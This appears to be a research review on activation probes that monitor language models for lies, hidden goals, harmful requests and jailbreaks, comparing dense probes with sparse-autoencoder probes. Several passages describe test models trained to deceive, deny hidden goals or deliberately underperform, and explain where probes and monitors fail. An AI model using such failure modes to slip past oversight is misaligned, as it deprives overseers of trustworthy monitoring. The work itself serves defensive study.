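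Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models (trained them further on new examples) to produce 13 test models with hidden behaviours. One, for instance, assumes that the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the old cut-off separated them little better than chance.

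When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, the probe's balanced accuracy was again about 0.5, so fine-tuning was not the main reason for its low accuracy. A second probe, which reads the activations after the question "did you lie in the last message?", reached 0.85 on the prompted model but had a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have lowered this probe's accuracy.

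### Long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini failed for a different reason. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores over the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

where *hⱼ* is the activation vector at token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. They trained it on short prompts and tested it on requests hidden among whole repositories of code. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

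Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens that score 4 each, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that score −1 each. The average score is −0.994 with the request and −1 without it. The direction *w* still scores the request's tokens correctly, but averaging almost erases the difference they make.

A variant with the same *w* supports this explanation. It scores a prompt by the highest value of a running average in which the weight of earlier tokens fades quickly. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but raised more false alarms, which is unsurprising when a high value could occur at any of hundreds of thousands of positions in a prompt. The other probes below replace the plain average with attention, which learns how much weight to give each token.

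| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

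Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Every classifier they tested still missed some attacks disguised with publicly known methods.

A probe restricted to interpretable directions would have the same problem with long prompts if it averaged over tokens in the same way. Comparisons between dense and restricted probes therefore have to use the same token pooling for both.

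### Where dense probes carry over

Dense probes sometimes work well on new data. In Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent experiment, the dense probe was nearly perfect. Dense probes also detect prompted lies fairly well across many models. Cooney and colleagues trained a new Goldowsky-Dill probe on each of 31 models and tested it on trivia answers under 64 prompts that gave the model various reasons to lie. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models.

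A perfect score on a new topic can still be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

How well a probe works on new data depends heavily on the property it is trained to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes for three properties on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The last column shows results for probes trained and tested on the same distribution, which indicates how much information about each property is available.

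| Property | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, real text | AUROC when trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| The reply is harmful to a person | 0.86 | 0.75 | at least 0.98 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

All three properties are about equally easy to detect within one kind of conversation, so the large differences in transfer can't come from missing information. Many of the test sets for harmful replies and instruction-following pair one prompt with a good and a bad reply, so a probe can't use the topic to tell the replies apart. The high-stakes test sets aren't paired this way, so a probe for high-stakes situations may succeed partly by detecting the topic.

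### Larger and more varied training sets

The results so far suggest that broadening a narrow training set makes a probe less likely to rely on a shortcut, provided the shortcut fails to predict the labels in the added data. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a more varied collection of instructions and found no overall gain. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large changes in both directions on individual models. By contrast, the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues improved greatly after one well-chosen addition to its training data.

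Checkervarty measured how much the other kinds of conversation help when the training set contains none of the target kind. For high-stakes situations, generated data without the target kind gave 95% of the improvement that the full set gave. The figure was about two thirds for instruction-following and only 51% for real text. Someone building a probe for instruction-following therefore has to anticipate the kinds of conversation it will be used on.

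The source of the training text may also affect how well probes hold up. Models rarely lie or misbehave spontaneously, so most training examples come from another model or from a script. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of how the data are generated varies greatly by behaviour. It is largest for behaviours that, like deception, depend more on the intent of a response than on its surface form. They also concluded that closing a gap between domains may take much more diverse training data.

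The largest test of this idea is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the final answer contradicts something established earlier or a well-known fact. Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. These include all four combinations of honest or deceptive first answer and honest or deceptive reply, so a probe can't use the honesty of the first answer as a shortcut to the honesty of the reply. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length. Where a model wrote its own lies, they added text from other sources so that a probe couldn't infer the label from who wrote the text.

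SHADE-Arena is a set of tasks in which an AI agent sometimes pursues a hidden side task that the user did not ask for. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on these tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions, even though almost none of the probes' training text came from the agents tested. On most of the larger models, averages of ordinary linear probes came within 0.05 of the more complex designs. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the best designs reached 0.98.

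The probes were still improving at 153,000 training examples. Every training set in that experiment contained all 28 kinds in equal numbers, so the improvement came from more examples of each kind and doesn't show how much adding new kinds would help. On long episodes in a second set of tasks, the probes gave too many false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task.

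Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on the fine-tuned Qwen models where Cooney and colleagues had seen such large drops. For most of them, the most complex probe design separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The improvement can't be attributed to the larger dataset alone, because the probe design and the selection of answers had also changed. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and measuring its preference between "yes" and "no", worked about as well as the probe.

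Training a probe on broad data only stops it from using shortcuts that fail on that data. On Gemma 4, the follow-up-question probe of Cooney and colleagues passed all three shortcut tests of von Klinski and colleagues almost perfectly. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, so it was probably using another, unidentified shortcut.

### When the label changes its meaning

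Some failures may come from how the data are labelled. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the claim is false, but whether it is a lie depends on whether it is judged by the character's beliefs or the default assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's beliefs, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. If they used the character's beliefs instead, the claim would be honest, and a probe that tracked those beliefs would be right.

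Fine-tuned models raise a similar difficulty, because a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They also checked a public dataset that treats some wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge as lies. An AI checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been correct.

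Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the user was a business customer, their probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the user was on the free tier, where the model doesn't promote the provider, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe detected only 2% of the supposed lies at a false alarm rate of 2%. In that setting, the model may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

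Their weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, was on a model that deliberately underperforms at maths and denies it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Without that example, the model may not have represented its own behaviour at all, in which case no probe could have detected it, whatever directions it used.

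## How a probe is restricted to chosen directions, and what that can rule out

Restricting a probe limits which classifiers training can produce. The hope is to exclude those that rely on shortcuts and keep a good one, but some methods that look restrictive exclude almost no classifiers.

### Restricting the weights

The simplest method is to choose some directions in advance and build the probe's own direction out of them. With the chosen directions as the columns of a matrix *D*, the requirement is

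w = Dβ

where β lists one weight per chosen direction. The score becomes

w·h = (Dβ)·h = β·(Dᵀh)

Dᵀh is the list of projections of *h* onto the chosen directions, so fitting β is the same as training an ordinary probe on these projections instead of on the full activation vectors. Any part of *h* perpendicular to all the chosen directions has no effect on the score, even on new data.

Restricting a probe to chosen directions does change the penalty on its weights. Ordinary training penalises ‖w‖², while a probe trained on projections usually penalises ‖β‖², and the two are always equal only if the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If ten of the directions are identical, the probe can give each one a tenth of the weight a single copy would need, which reduces the total penalty to 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10 of what it would be for that copy. A shortcut that appears in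 many near-copies therefore incurs a smaller penalty.

PCs are at right angles by construction, so this problem doesn't arise. Yoo and Skapars compute the 100 PCs with the most variance in their training activations, keep some of them, and fit logistic regression to the projections. They centre, scale and project new data using the means, scales and PCs of the training data. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines is a cruder version that keeps only the top PCs and fits without a penalty.

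The directions can also represent named concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained image network. For each concept, such as stripes, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, fit a linear classifier to the network's activations, and take the vector *cᵢ* perpendicular to the decision boundary. An image with activations *h* gets the concept score h·cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖², and a sparse linear classifier predicts the label from these scores. The result is a linear probe confined to the span of the concept vectors. The concept images can come from a different dataset, and if there are none, a model trained on images and captions can turn the word "stripes" into a vector.

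This is much less work than the original method, in which Koh and colleagues trained the network itself to predict the concepts, but the concept scores are less accurate. When they fitted linear probes for the clinical signs to an ordinary x-ray network, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for their bottleneck network. Each concept vector is also a dense probe, so it can itself learn a shortcut.

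If the concepts are too few for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear classifier that reads the full activations and makes up for what the concepts miss. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of objects, a classifier on 170 concepts was 52.0% accurate, and adding the second classifier raised its accuracy to 68.0%. An unrestricted classifier was 70.1% accurate. However, the second classifier also removes the restriction, because it can put weight on any direction, including a shortcut.

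### Latents and reconstructions

A sparse probe on SAE latents has the score

score = Σ βᵢzᵢ + b

where the sum runs over *k* chosen latents. Another option is to offer the probe every latent and replace the usual penalty with τΣ|βᵢ|, called an L1 penalty. The squared penalty barely resists a very small weight, but the L1 penalty resists it as strongly as a large one, so most weights end up at exactly zero.

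A third possibility is to train on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of *h*. Since ĥ = Dz + c,

w·ĥ = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

Such a probe uses all the latents, but it can't set their weights independently. Each latent's weight is the overlap between its dictionary direction and *w*. The method doesn't limit the number of latents, so it is of little use as a defence. Smith and colleagues used it to find out how much relevant information their SAEs had lost.

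*Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines several of these ideas for images. The method selects named concepts and rebuilds each image's activations as a sparse combination of the concept directions. It then trains a linear layer on the rebuilt activations, so the classifier can't use any information that the concepts can't express.

### Large dictionaries

A set of directions restricts *w* only if it does not span the activation space. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that Kantamneni and colleagues probed, *h* has 3,584 entries, while the SAE has about 131,000 directions. Unless those directions are extremely redundant, they span the space, and every *w* can be produced by infinitely many choices of β.

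A probe can be accurate even when its directions are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. They assume that the activations lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace and that the network's last layer is linear. With at least *m* random directions, they construct a classifier that recovers the activations exactly from the random scores and makes the same predictions as the original network. High accuracy with a large set of concepts is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses the concepts its directions are named after.

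With a large dictionary, the probe is restricted only by the limit on the number of latents or by a person's choice of which latents to allow. If the limit is high and nobody inspects the latents, the probe is nearly as unrestricted as a dense one.

### Why latent probes are not a subset of linear probes

A latent probe is not just a linear probe with fewer options, because it can compute some functions of *h* that no linear probe can. Each latent is ReLU(eᵢ·h + aᵢ), where *eᵢ* is a row of the encoder matrix and *aᵢ* its offset, rather than a projection of *h*. For example, suppose *t* is the projection of *h* onto some direction, one latent equals ReLU(t), and another equals ReLU(−t). With equal weights they add up to |t|, which is large when *t* is far from zero on either side.

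In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A rule that is linear in the concepts can then be nonlinear in the activations. In a small example, three concept directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, with the first pointing along the horizontal axis. The label is positive when the first concept's strength exceeds 0.7.

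An input with the first and second concepts at strength 1 lies at (0.5, 0.87), and one with the first and third at strength 1 lies at (0.5, −0.87). Both are positive examples. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0), is an input with only the first concept, at strength 0.5. This is a negative example. No straight line can separate two points from the point halfway between them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while linear methods need about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is too few for the linear methods.

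SAEs get only part of this advantage, because their encoders are almost linear. In the example with three directions, the first concept's strength is x + 0.58|y| wherever it is active, and a single linear step followed by a ReLU can't compute that exactly. For a similar reason, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with one that repeats its step five times.

Neither type of probe is therefore a special case of the other, since a few latents can't reproduce most linear probes and no linear probe can reproduce most combinations of latents. The nonlinearity also makes deletion less thorough. Confining *w* to a span guarantees that anything orthogonal to the span has no effect, whereas deleting one latent leaves the others whose encoder rows respond to the same direction.

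### The argument for few directions

The usual argument for sparsity is that the true rule involves a few concepts, and that a probe limited to a few clean features is less able to rely on odd mixtures of thousands of weak cues. A more specific argument is that sparsity can keep a probe from memorising exceptions. In the example with 100 bird photographs, the background probe needed weights on the noise to fit the ten exceptions. Without the noise entries, a probe can get all 100 right only if it gives the bird more influence than the background, and the shortest such probe gives the background no weight.

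Limiting the number of latents a probe can use greatly reduces this kind of memorising. With 1,000 randomly labelled prompts, a dense probe with 3,584 weights can almost always fit every label. If the probe can use only one of 131,000 unrelated latents, each active on half the prompts, the best latent matches about 57% of the labels. A sparse probe that relies on a shortcut is therefore likely to misclassify the training examples where the shortcut fails, and these errors raise its loss and are visible to a person checking the results.

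Smith and colleagues found the argument less convincing after their own experiments, and listed several ways it can fail. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a muddled form, or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent the shortcuts just as well as the true signal, in which case sparsity won't favour the signal. They suspect a mixture of these. Better SAEs might fix muddled or missing concepts, but they wouldn't make harmful intent simpler if it is complicated, or stop the dictionary from representing shortcuts well. Marks also calls the conceptual arguments for the hypothesis "somewhat weak".

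Sparsity can make a probe rely more on a shortcut when the property it detects is complicated. In one example, the core signal consists of 50 independent cues, each of which agrees with the label 60% of the time in every distribution. A single shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% afterwards. Every feature is 1 or −1, and there is enough data to find the best weights for the training distribution. The best weight on the shortcut is then about 5.4 times the weight on each cue.

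A dense probe is 96% accurate in training and about 87% accurate after the shift. A probe restricted to the 16 latents whose averages differ most between the classes uses the shortcut and 15 of the cues, and its accuracy falls from 91% in training to 60% after the shift. When the shortcut is wrong, 50 weak cues usually outweigh it, but 15 seldom do.

### Choosing the latents

Finding the best *k* features out of thousands is computationally hard in general, so most researchers score each feature separately and keep the top *k*. Kantamneni and colleagues score a latent by

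|average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

and fit a probe with an L1 penalty to the winners. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) follows the same rule for its SAE probes. It is quick and simple, but it depends on each latent's scale.

Suppose the synthetic model with a core feature, a shortcut and noise has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for the core, one for the shortcut and one for each of about 2,000 noise dimensions. Unlike real latents, these features can be negative. The core feature averages 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, so its score is 2. The shortcut feature is five times its attribute, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so the feature's class averages are 4 and −4 and its score is 8. With 1,000 examples, the best noise feature scores about 0.1 by chance.

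A probe allowed one feature therefore selects the shortcut. It is 90% accurate in training, but once the correlation disappears it is 50% accurate, no better than guessing. This happens even though the dictionary is perfect and the chosen feature has a clear meaning. At a correlation of 0.8, the probe would select any shortcut more than 1.25 times as large as the core feature.

Other rules choose the core feature:

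| Rule | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference between class averages | 2 | 8 |
| The same difference in standard deviations | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| Accuracy of the feature on its own | 100% | 90% |
| Mutual information between the feature's sign and the label | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent is active, so the scale of a latent's activations doesn't affect its selection. It then standardises the selected latents.

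These rules work here because the core feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. If the core feature's spread is 1 instead of 0.1, the feature classifies only 84% of examples correctly, and every rule in the table favours the shortcut. The core feature would still be 84% accurate after the shift, while the shortcut would be 50% accurate, but you couldn't tell that from the training distribution.

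Allowing a second feature helps in the original example, because even the raw rule then picks both the shortcut and the core feature. If the probe is then fitted with a squared penalty and τ below about 0.04, the core feature gets enough weight to classify the exceptions correctly, but with a stronger penalty the probe still gets them wrong.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which probes individual neurons, describes more careful searches. One repeatedly refits the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest weights. Another finds a provably best set of *k* neurons, but only for small *k*. Both first filter neurons by the difference between class averages, so they could discard a small-scale core feature before the search begins. Ranking by raw weight is instead biased against large-scale features, because they need only a small weight to change the score. To correct for this, Yoo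 and Skapars multiply each PC's probe weight by that PC's standard deviation before ranking the PCs.

Keeping the top PCs would also work poorly in the synthetic model, because they contain the shortcut, followed by noise. The first PC has a variance of about 26 and consists almost entirely of the shortcut. The remaining part of the core feature has a variance of 0.37, while the largest noise PCs reach about 1.2 in a sample of 1,000.

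### L1 penalties and scale

An L1 penalty seems to avoid the problem of ranking features, since the fit itself decides which weights are zero. But it favours large features too. If *sᵢ* is the standard deviation of a latent and vᵢ = sᵢβᵢ is the amount by which one standard deviation moves the score, the penalty is

τ Σ|βᵢ| = τ Σ|vᵢ| / sᵢ

Changing the score by a given amount through the shortcut adds a fifth as much to the penalty as changing it through the core feature. Under the squared penalty, it adds a twenty-fifth as much.

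When τ is large enough, all the weights are zero. As τ falls, features enter the probe one by one. If the classes are equally common, the feature with the largest raw difference between class averages enters first, when τ drops below a quarter of that difference. In the synthetic model, the shortcut enters at τ = 2. If we ignore the small random spread, the core feature enters only at τ = 0.21, and the probe doesn't classify the exceptions correctly until τ is below 0.125.

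Smith and colleagues selected latents both by the difference between averages and by adjusting an L1 penalty until about *k* remained, then refitted the probe on each selection. The two methods generally gave similar results, which is less surprising because both start from the same latent when the classes are balanced.

Standardising the features first removes the advantage that large features have. The core feature then enters at τ = 0.5. The shortcut never enters, because once the probe uses the core feature, adding the shortcut always improves the fit by less than it increases the penalty. As with whitening, this helps only if the large features are the misleading ones. Standardising also magnifies latents that are active on very few training examples, since their standard deviations are small.

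### Deleting the shortcut, or missing the core feature

If someone reads the descriptions, recognises the shortcut and deletes it, every rule selects the core feature and the probe is accurate in both distributions. Marks argues that this deletion is valuable because it needs no labelled examples that separate the shortcut from the label, as long as someone knows what the shortcut is.

Sparsity contributes little in this case. A dense probe can ignore the same shortcut if its direction, taken with length 1 as *s*, is subtracted from every activation vector:

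h′ = h − (s·h)s

In the synthetic model with 2,000 noise dimensions, a max-margin probe trained on h′ would have an average margin of about 0.8 on new examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 from noise, so it would classify almost all of them correctly. Comparing a sparse probe with deletions to a dense probe without them would therefore make the effect of the deletions look like an effect of sparsity.

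The restriction fails if the dictionary lacks the core feature. A one-feature probe then uses the shortcut, whatever rule selects the feature, and if the shortcut has been deleted, only noise is left. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in synthetic data, although they explained about 71% of the variance. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a dense linear probe predicted errors in a neutrino's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for that property. A combination of latents might still have passed.

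Deleting the shortcut can lower accuracy when the dictionary has no clean core feature. Suppose the dictionary contains the shortcut and a blended feature equal to the core feature plus a fifth of the shortcut. The blend is about 2 or −2 when the shortcut agrees with the label and close to zero when it doesn't, so on its own it is 95% accurate in training and 75% accurate after the shift. A probe that may use both features can recover the core feature exactly by subtracting a fifth of the shortcut from the blend. Deleting the shortcut makes this impossible, so a deletion that looks sensible lowers the best accuracy a probe can reach after the shift from 100% to 75%.

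| Features available | What the probe uses | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, shortcut, noise | Shortcut, chosen by raw difference | 90% | 50% |
| Core, shortcut, noise | Core, chosen by accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Core, noise | Core | 100% | 100% |
| Shortcut, noise | Shortcut | 90% | 50% |
| Noise | Best noise feature | About 55% | 50% |
| Blend, noise | Blend | 95% | 75% |
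| Blend, shortcut, noise | Blend minus a fifth of the shortcut | 100% | 100% |

### When the restriction works

In the synthetic model, the shift changes only how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The distribution of examples with a given label and attribute stays the same. So if no allowed probe responds to the attribute, and the two classes stay equally common, the shift can't change a probe's accuracy. A restricted probe can beat a dense one only if the allowed features also include a good enough version of the core feature and the dense probe was losing accuracy because of the shortcut.

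Restricting a probe to interpretable directions has no benefit if the dense probe already ignores the shortcut. Making the dictionary interpretable doesn't help if it spans the activation space and the probe can use any number of its features. Even a tight limit on the number of features doesn't help if the selection rule chooses only shortcuts.

Restricting the probe does harm when the dictionary lacks the core feature, when that feature is spread over many more latents than the probe may use, or when the probe needs a deleted feature to cancel part of a blended feature.

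## Tests of sparse probes built on autoencoder features

Several groups have compared sparse probes on SAE latents with dense probes on the activations of real language models. In the comparisons described in this section, the researchers chose latents by how well they matched the training labels and did not accept or reject any because of their meaning.

### From neurons to latents

Sparse probing of language models predates the use of SAEs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues limited probes to a few neurons. When they limited probes to one neuron, they found some neurons that respond to a single recognisable feature. Many others respond to several unrelated features. An SAE should separate these features, so its latents looked like better inputs for a sparse probe.

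In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on autoencoder latents to detect text about biological weapons in a synthetic dataset. They summarised each latent by its highest value at any token of the prompt. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the latent probes did slightly better than the baseline. The test used only one dataset, and the baseline later turned out to be weak.

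### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the advantage held more widely, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a historical figure was a politician. All the probes in the main tests used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the prompt, at the layer where the baselines did best. The baselines, fitted to the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings of each. The sparse probes used the top 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three sizes.

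With this many candidates, choosing the best method by its test score would overstate its performance. Suppose every method is equally good and each test AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of two methods will then look about 0.006 better than it is, and the best of ten about 0.015 better, so someone who tried ten SAEs and reported only the best would find an advantage that doesn't exist.

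For each dataset, the researchers picked the raw-activation method with the highest AUROC on held-out validation data, then recorded its test AUROC. They then added the latent probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much latent probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding latent probes to the baselines slightly lowered the average test AUROC. A method can score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on the test, and adding several latent probes at once creates more chances for this. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this may count against latents. But latents were also behind on average when the researchers skipped the validation step and compared the best latent probe directly with the best baseline.

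To make a dense probe harder to train, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Latents gave no meaningful average gain at any training size, class balance or level of label noise. At the smallest sizes, many methods had perfect validation scores and the tie-breaking rule favoured latents, so the procedure often picked a latent probe, still without a gain. These results also held on Llama 3.1 8B. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the increase was not statistically significant.

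On almost all the datasets, test AUROC kept improving as the limit on latents rose from 1 to 512. Part of this may be due to the selection rule, which favours latents with large values. According to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for scale improved probes with fewer than 32 latents, while larger probes did well enough without it. The 16-latent probes might therefore have done better with this correction.

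None of this involves a change of distribution. For that they used eight further test sets, with up to 300 examples each:

- two harder versions of existing tasks, on grammar and on logical entailment;
- three tasks on spotting a phrase such as "living room", with the text put into another language;
- three tasks on historical figures, with altered spellings of the names or with cartoon characters in their place.

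Here they compared plain logistic regression with one latent probe fixed in advance, and logistic regression did better overall.

Two features of this test limit what it can show about shortcuts. First, they chose the SAE because its latents had published descriptions, but it has fewer active latents than some of the others they tried, and their probes generally did better with more active latents. Second, none of the eight shifts reverses a known shortcut. Translating a prompt into French, for example, tests whether a probe works in French but doesn't show whether it had been relying on punctuation.

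### Pooling over tokens

A last-token probe misses whatever the network computed at earlier tokens and did not carry forward. Bricken and colleagues had used all the tokens, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this explained the earlier success. On a random sample of 60 datasets, they took each latent's highest value over the prompt and fitted probes to 128 latents. This pooling raised the share of datasets on which latent probes beat last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%.

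Bricken and colleagues also pooled the raw activations for their baseline, taking the highest value of each entry across tokens. This works badly because a single entry usually has no meaning on its own. Suppose the activations have two entries and the property is present when their sum is large. One text has tokens (2, 2) and (0, 0), so its largest sum is 4. Another has tokens (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and both sums are 0. Taking the highest value of each entry gives (2, 2) for both texts, so no probe on the pooled entries can tell them apart, whereas a latent that responds to the sum would.

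An attention probe is a fairer baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used one of the form

score = Σ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hᵢ)

Training fits both the vector *q*, which sets the weight of each token, and the direction *v*, which scores each token. When pooled or last-token probes were selected by validation score for each method, latents did better on only 8.7% of the datasets.

Pooling latents gained 17.4 percentage points against a baseline given one token, and 6.5 points against a baseline given every token. The counts are small: the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, which suggests that the tally left out some of the 60 datasets and that the differences came from about eight datasets.

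The two lead researchers had published a more hopeful post a few months earlier, in which latents seemed to help with very small or corrupted datasets. In a later post, signed Subhash and Josh, they call the new results "substantially more negative" and say that latents repeatedly looked promising until they worked harder on the baseline.

### Harmful intent with unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues designed their experiment around a change of distribution. They probed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get a model to comply. Their training set, built from HarmBench and Alpaca, used four jailbreaks, including role-play instructions and a string of odd characters found by automated search.

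They also made prompts that contain a harmful request but are harmless as a whole. For example, a prompt might ask how many words the request has, or list it among other instructions and tell the model to ignore it.

The shifted test set had two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were absent from the training set. The harmless tasks were repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words. The prompts came from other collections, including AdvBench and a set of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Where jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, Smith and colleagues put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014 and the shifted test set had 3,850.

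The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with around 20 latents fit it and were nearly perfect on the validation prompts, so validation scores barely distinguished them from the dense probe, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

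Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These are the losses in score compared with a dense probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Loss on held-out prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Retrained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

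A loss of 0.048 would bring the AUROC down to about 0.95. These probes had no limit on latents, so sparsity can't be the whole reason for the poor transfer. Differences in pooling are also an unlikely explanation. Taking the highest value over the prompt worked only slightly better than reading one fixed token, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

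The dense probe's near-perfect score is surprising, given that the probes of Wang and colleagues missed most of the malicious prompts in unfamiliar collections. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues' training set penalised reliance on alarming words, since a probe that used this shortcut would have misclassified the prompts that only ask for a word count. With the dense probe at 0.999, a restricted probe had very little room to improve, so the experiment could show that sparsity does harm, but hardly that it helps.

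One commenter in the discussion that included Marks argued that the comparison was unfair to SAEs for another reason. The labels are based on a human definition of harmful intent, which a dense probe fits directly. The model may use a slightly different concept, and a good SAE would find the model's version. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study models, but it matters less for a monitor, which has to flag what people consider harmful.

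Smith and colleagues also cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found in their work on deception that ordinary linear probes did better than probes on SAE latents.

### Moderation at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts, for wrong answers to factual questions, and for the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about half a million latents. They took each latent's highest value over the passage and kept the 1,000 latents for which the average of this value differed most between classes.

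On data like the training data, these probes generally beat a dense probe at the last token. They did not for sentiment with few training examples, probably because the last token holds most of the information and the other tokens add noise. Tillman and Mossing recommend latent probes for cases where extra computation at the time of use is impractical.

The advantage depended on pooling. Probes on latents did much better with pooling than without it, while taking the highest value of each raw entry made the dense probe worse. The latent probes did just as well when each latent's value was pooled before the SAE set weak values to zero. At that stage, a latent's value is only a projection of the activations plus an offset. The SAE therefore seems to have helped by supplying directions along which taking a maximum makes sense, with little contribution from the sparseness of its output.

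They did not include an attention probe, but they did test another way of collecting information from the whole passage. They appended a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and read the activations at the end. With plenty of training data, a dense probe on these activations did about as well as the latent probe, and with little data it did better. Combining the question with latents added almost nothing, as one would expect if both methods mainly give the probe the same information.

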